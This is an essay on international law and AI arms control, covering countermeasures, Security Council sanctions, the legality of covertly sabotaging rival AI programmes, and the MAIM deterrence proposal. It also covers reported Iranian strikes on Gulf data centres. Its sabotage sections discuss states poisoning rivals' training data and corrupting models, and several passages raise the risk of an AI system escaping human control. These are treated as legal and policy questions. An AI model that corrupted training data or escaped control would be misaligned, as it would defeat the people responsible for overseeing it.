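A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, is the usual statement of their limits. An injured state may suspend an obligation it owes to the wrongdoer in order to make the wrongdoer comply. It must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It must end when the breach ends, and it may never involve force.

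In 1978, for example, France stopped Pan Am from using a smaller plane for the last leg of its flights to Paris. The United States prepared to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles, and arbitrators accepted this as a proportionate response.

If a member of an AI treaty exceeded the treaty's cap, another member could respond by suspending landing rights or a patent agreement. Every member could probably claim to be injured, because each one's restraint depends on everyone else's. Deleting the offender's model weights would be much harder to justify, since the offender might have no other copy. Members could also suspend the AI treaty, but that would restart the race they had signed it to prevent.

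A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If the suspected data centre turns out to have stayed under the cap, the state that suspended landing rights is the one in breach. To take countermeasures against a non-member, members would have to find some other obligation it had broken. Its government might have broken one if it did nothing while the country's AI agents repeatedly broke into foreign hospitals' computer systems, but the size of the country's training runs would not be enough.

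### The Security Council and North Korea

The Security Council can impose obligations on any UN member, including one that has refused a treaty. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. India and others objected that the Council was legislating for the world. The Council could impose similar requirements for AI if it first found that a certain kind of AI development threatened the peace.

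North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. After its first nuclear test, in October 2006, the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that it retract the withdrawal and ordered it to act in line with the obligations of the treaty's members. The Council thus reimposed the treaty's duties without North Korea's consent. By the end of 2017, further resolutions had banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports.

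Despite sanctions, North Korea followed its first nuclear test in 2006 with five more by September 2017, and it kept enlarging its arsenal. China and Russia voted for every major round of sanctions through 2017, then vetoed a new round in May 2022. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked violations.

The veto is a much larger obstacle for AI, because it protects the two countries with most of the advanced developers.

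The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a partial way round the Security Council veto. The Council lifted its sanctions on condition that any party to the deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though China and Russia refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this procedure, although the permanent members have never accepted it for themselves.

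### Is sabotage lawful?

A government that cannot get the Council's approval may act secretly instead. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that Chinese developers use to train AI. In their view, this would rarely amount to a use of force. It might be unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but a carefully limited operation might break no rule. They say they are not advocating such operations.

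Corn and Jensen also find it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. They add that the research is not usually an unlawful intervention that would justify countermeasures.

The argument that a state may sabotage a rival's AI programme depends on a disputed assumption, that entering a foreign network breaks no rule by itself. France and the African Union would consider the intrusion unlawful even if no data were altered. A government also seems to have little reason to sabotage a rival's AI programme except to take away some of the rival's control over it, which several states count as coercion. The argument would also allow China to poison American training data on the same terms.

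### Can a forecast justify an attack?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to begin. They often cite a letter from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster about the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces burned in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system next year falls far short of that standard.

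Some lawyers argue that a state may use force at its last chance to protect itself, even if the attack it fears is some way off. This is the best legal argument for attacking an AI project. If a new system could disable a rival's defences in an afternoon, the rival might be unable to protect itself once the attack began. But the rival would still need evidence that someone had decided to attack. A dangerous capability has never been enough, or any state could lawfully bomb a neighbour that acquired better missiles. The argument also does not cover the risk that developers lose control of a system, since an accident is not an armed attack.

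Israel relied on a similar argument on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad. It said that Iraq meant to make bombs there, and that an attack after the reactor had started running would have spread radiation over the city. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had been inspecting the site. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, but it imposed no sanctions. Resolution 487 also recognised the sovereign right of Iraq and all other states to establish "programmes of technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. A government whose data centre had been bombed would certainly cite that passage.

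The Council adopted no such condemnation of the 2025 strikes on Iran. The United States, which could have vetoed any criticism, had taken part in the strikes and told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence. The BRICS group, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. The American veto power explains the Council's silence just as well as a shift toward more permissive law would.

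The plea of necessity excuses a breach of an obligation in an emergency, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. Necessity can never excuse aggression, so at most it might cover a cyber operation that fell short of force. Kurosaki considers the plea poorly suited even to cases where someone has already secretly corrupted a model, because the danger is still latent.

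The International Court of Justice considered a predicted danger in 1997. Hungary had stopped work on a dam it had promised Czechoslovakia it would build, pleading necessity on the grounds that the dam would ruin the water supply and the landscape. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest but found the dangers too uncertain. It added that a distant peril could count as imminent if its arrival was "certain and inevitable". Hardly anyone who warns about advanced AI claims that much, and a state that called disaster inevitable would have to explain why it was building similar systems. A state that has contributed to an emergency cannot plead necessity, which probably excludes the United States and China.

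### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not it is legal, and want to turn this into a stable system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

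The reasoning starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. Suppose China learned that an American company was about to begin one. If it worked, the United States might gain weapons that made China's nuclear arsenal useless. If it went wrong, people might lose control of the system, and China would suffer along with everyone else. China would therefore have a strong reason to wreck the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should start a recursion.

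Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage is credible because large data centres are hard to hide or bury and security at AI companies is poor. Sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. They want governments to explain these steps to each other, build data centres away from cities, and gradually replace spying with inspection. They say they are not calling for attacks.

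MAIM is harder to justify legally than nuclear deterrence because a state practising it would act before anything had happened to it, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. The Charter forbids threats of force as well as force, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A standing threat to bomb a rival's data centres is therefore unlawful.

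Even the milder steps are hard to justify. In arguing that sabotage can be lawful, Corn and Jensen assume that the operation does not try to dictate the target's choices. But to deter a rival, a government has to tell it what to stop doing, so the more clearly the government states its threat, the more the threat looks like coercion.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American think tank RAND, call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They think the coercive party is the state that pursues total dominance, and that pursuing it can be considered an act of war. This argument has some moral force against a government that openly seeks to dominate others. But most advanced AI comes from companies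 selling products, and a rival would have to guess whether a government meant to use the next model for conquest. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, but a prediction that the law will change does not make an attack lawful today.

The first strategic objection concerns detection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the other side can monitor the red line and that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it. A missile launch meets both conditions, but an intelligence recursion may meet neither, because a company can hand over research to AI a little at a time. David Abecassis fears that a recursion could also be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to him that most projections allow months or years, and that better monitoring would let governments set earlier red lines.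 Their reply is reasonable, but the monitoring would require much the same access as a treaty would.

Rehman and colleagues also warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the AI race, which they think would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM. They are partly right, but a government that has prepared its sabotage and announced when it will use it has less time to question its intelligence, and may feel it must act to keep its threat credible.

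*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protect their systems well enough against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles remains, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. That advice is awkward because the defences that stop foreign saboteurs also stop criminals from stealing the model weights.

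Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, since the state would lose its programme whether it gave in or was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can still push the rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. This claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that deterrence can prevent superintelligence.

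According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to be sufficiently able to monitor and sabotage the other's work. Perhaps a handful of states could meet that standard. The rest would live under rules enforced by the strongest, an outcome the International Court of Justice feared when it ruled against Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters.

Two RAND proposals aim to make rivals less desperate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough that an attacker would gain little from using AI against it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience has a legal advantage over every other response to a refusing state, because a government can repair its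 own software and protect its own power grid without anyone's consent. Resilience would not help much if an AI system escaped all human control.

### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked data centres during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February. According to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), drones directly hit two of the company's facilities in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of March, and another drone damaged a third facility, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

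Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including an AI model used for intelligence, though Kahn found no evidence on whether the strikes disrupted it. An analysis in The Conversation (2026) suggests that Iran may instead have hit these buildings because they were large, fragile and undefended.

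Iran struck again on 1 April. Bahrain confirmed a fire at an Amazon facility, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), and Iran's Revolutionary Guards repeated that such centres supported enemy operations. They also claimed to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai, and described both attacks as a response to the killing of Iranians, as bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports. In July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site in retaliation for American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. (Stauffacher dates the Gulf strikes to June, but news reports place them in March, April and July.)

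Iran's strikes are not a precedent for enforcing a rule about AI, because Iran did not accuse anyone of breaking one. They do show that a few drones can put a data centre out of action, as Hendrycks and colleagues assumed. The computers belonged to American companies, but the buildings stood in the Emirates and Bahrain, and local people lost access to their banks. If a treaty's members bombed a rented data centre abroad to stop a non-member's training run, they would be attacking the host country too.

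### What force and agreement achieved

Iran's nuclear programme is the clearest comparison, because governments tried both methods on it. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

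The bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, a larger physical setback than any sanction had caused. It also left outsiders knowing much less. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the uranium was still unaccounted for, and that inspectors had visited only an undamaged power station in the previous quarter. Iran had declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

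Western governments blame Iran for refusing access. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says this reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran is still legally bound to admit the inspectors, but the bombing gave it a grievance that made access harder to obtain. The bombing did not settle the matter either, since nuclear sites came under fire again in the 2026 war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). This is a problem for MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, because MAIM depends on monitoring rivals and such attacks can end that monitoring.

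North Korea's record is similar, though less clear-cut. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production for eight years, under inspection, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. But North Korea also secretly worked on enriching uranium, the promised reactors fell years behind schedule, and the agreement collapsed in 2002. The agreement delayed the bomb, although North Korea still wanted one. The years of sanctions that followed did not delay it as long.

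The evidence from Iraq is mixed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme through Iraqi sources, concluded that the 1981 attack led Saddam Hussein to turn a vague intention into a secret weapons programme. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Inspectors dismantled the secret programme after the 1991 war, under terms the Security Council imposed on the defeated country. This coercion worked, but it took a war and years of access on the ground. Israel's destruction of a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 is a better example for supporters of force, because Syria never rebuilt it.

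Sanctions also helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They had badly damaged its economy, and most of its leaders wanted them lifted. But Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 while the sanctions were tightening, and it removed centrifuges only when it was offered something in return. The sanctions were useful because the United States and the other governments involved were willing to lift them.

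An AI programme might take longer to replace equipment lost in an attack than Iran's nuclear programme did, because Iran builds its own centrifuges but very few factories in the world make advanced chips. It would recover faster in another respect, because its owner could keep the weights of its best model on a few hard drives in another building. Outsiders would have even less chance of finding those drives than the IAEA has had of finding Iran's uranium.
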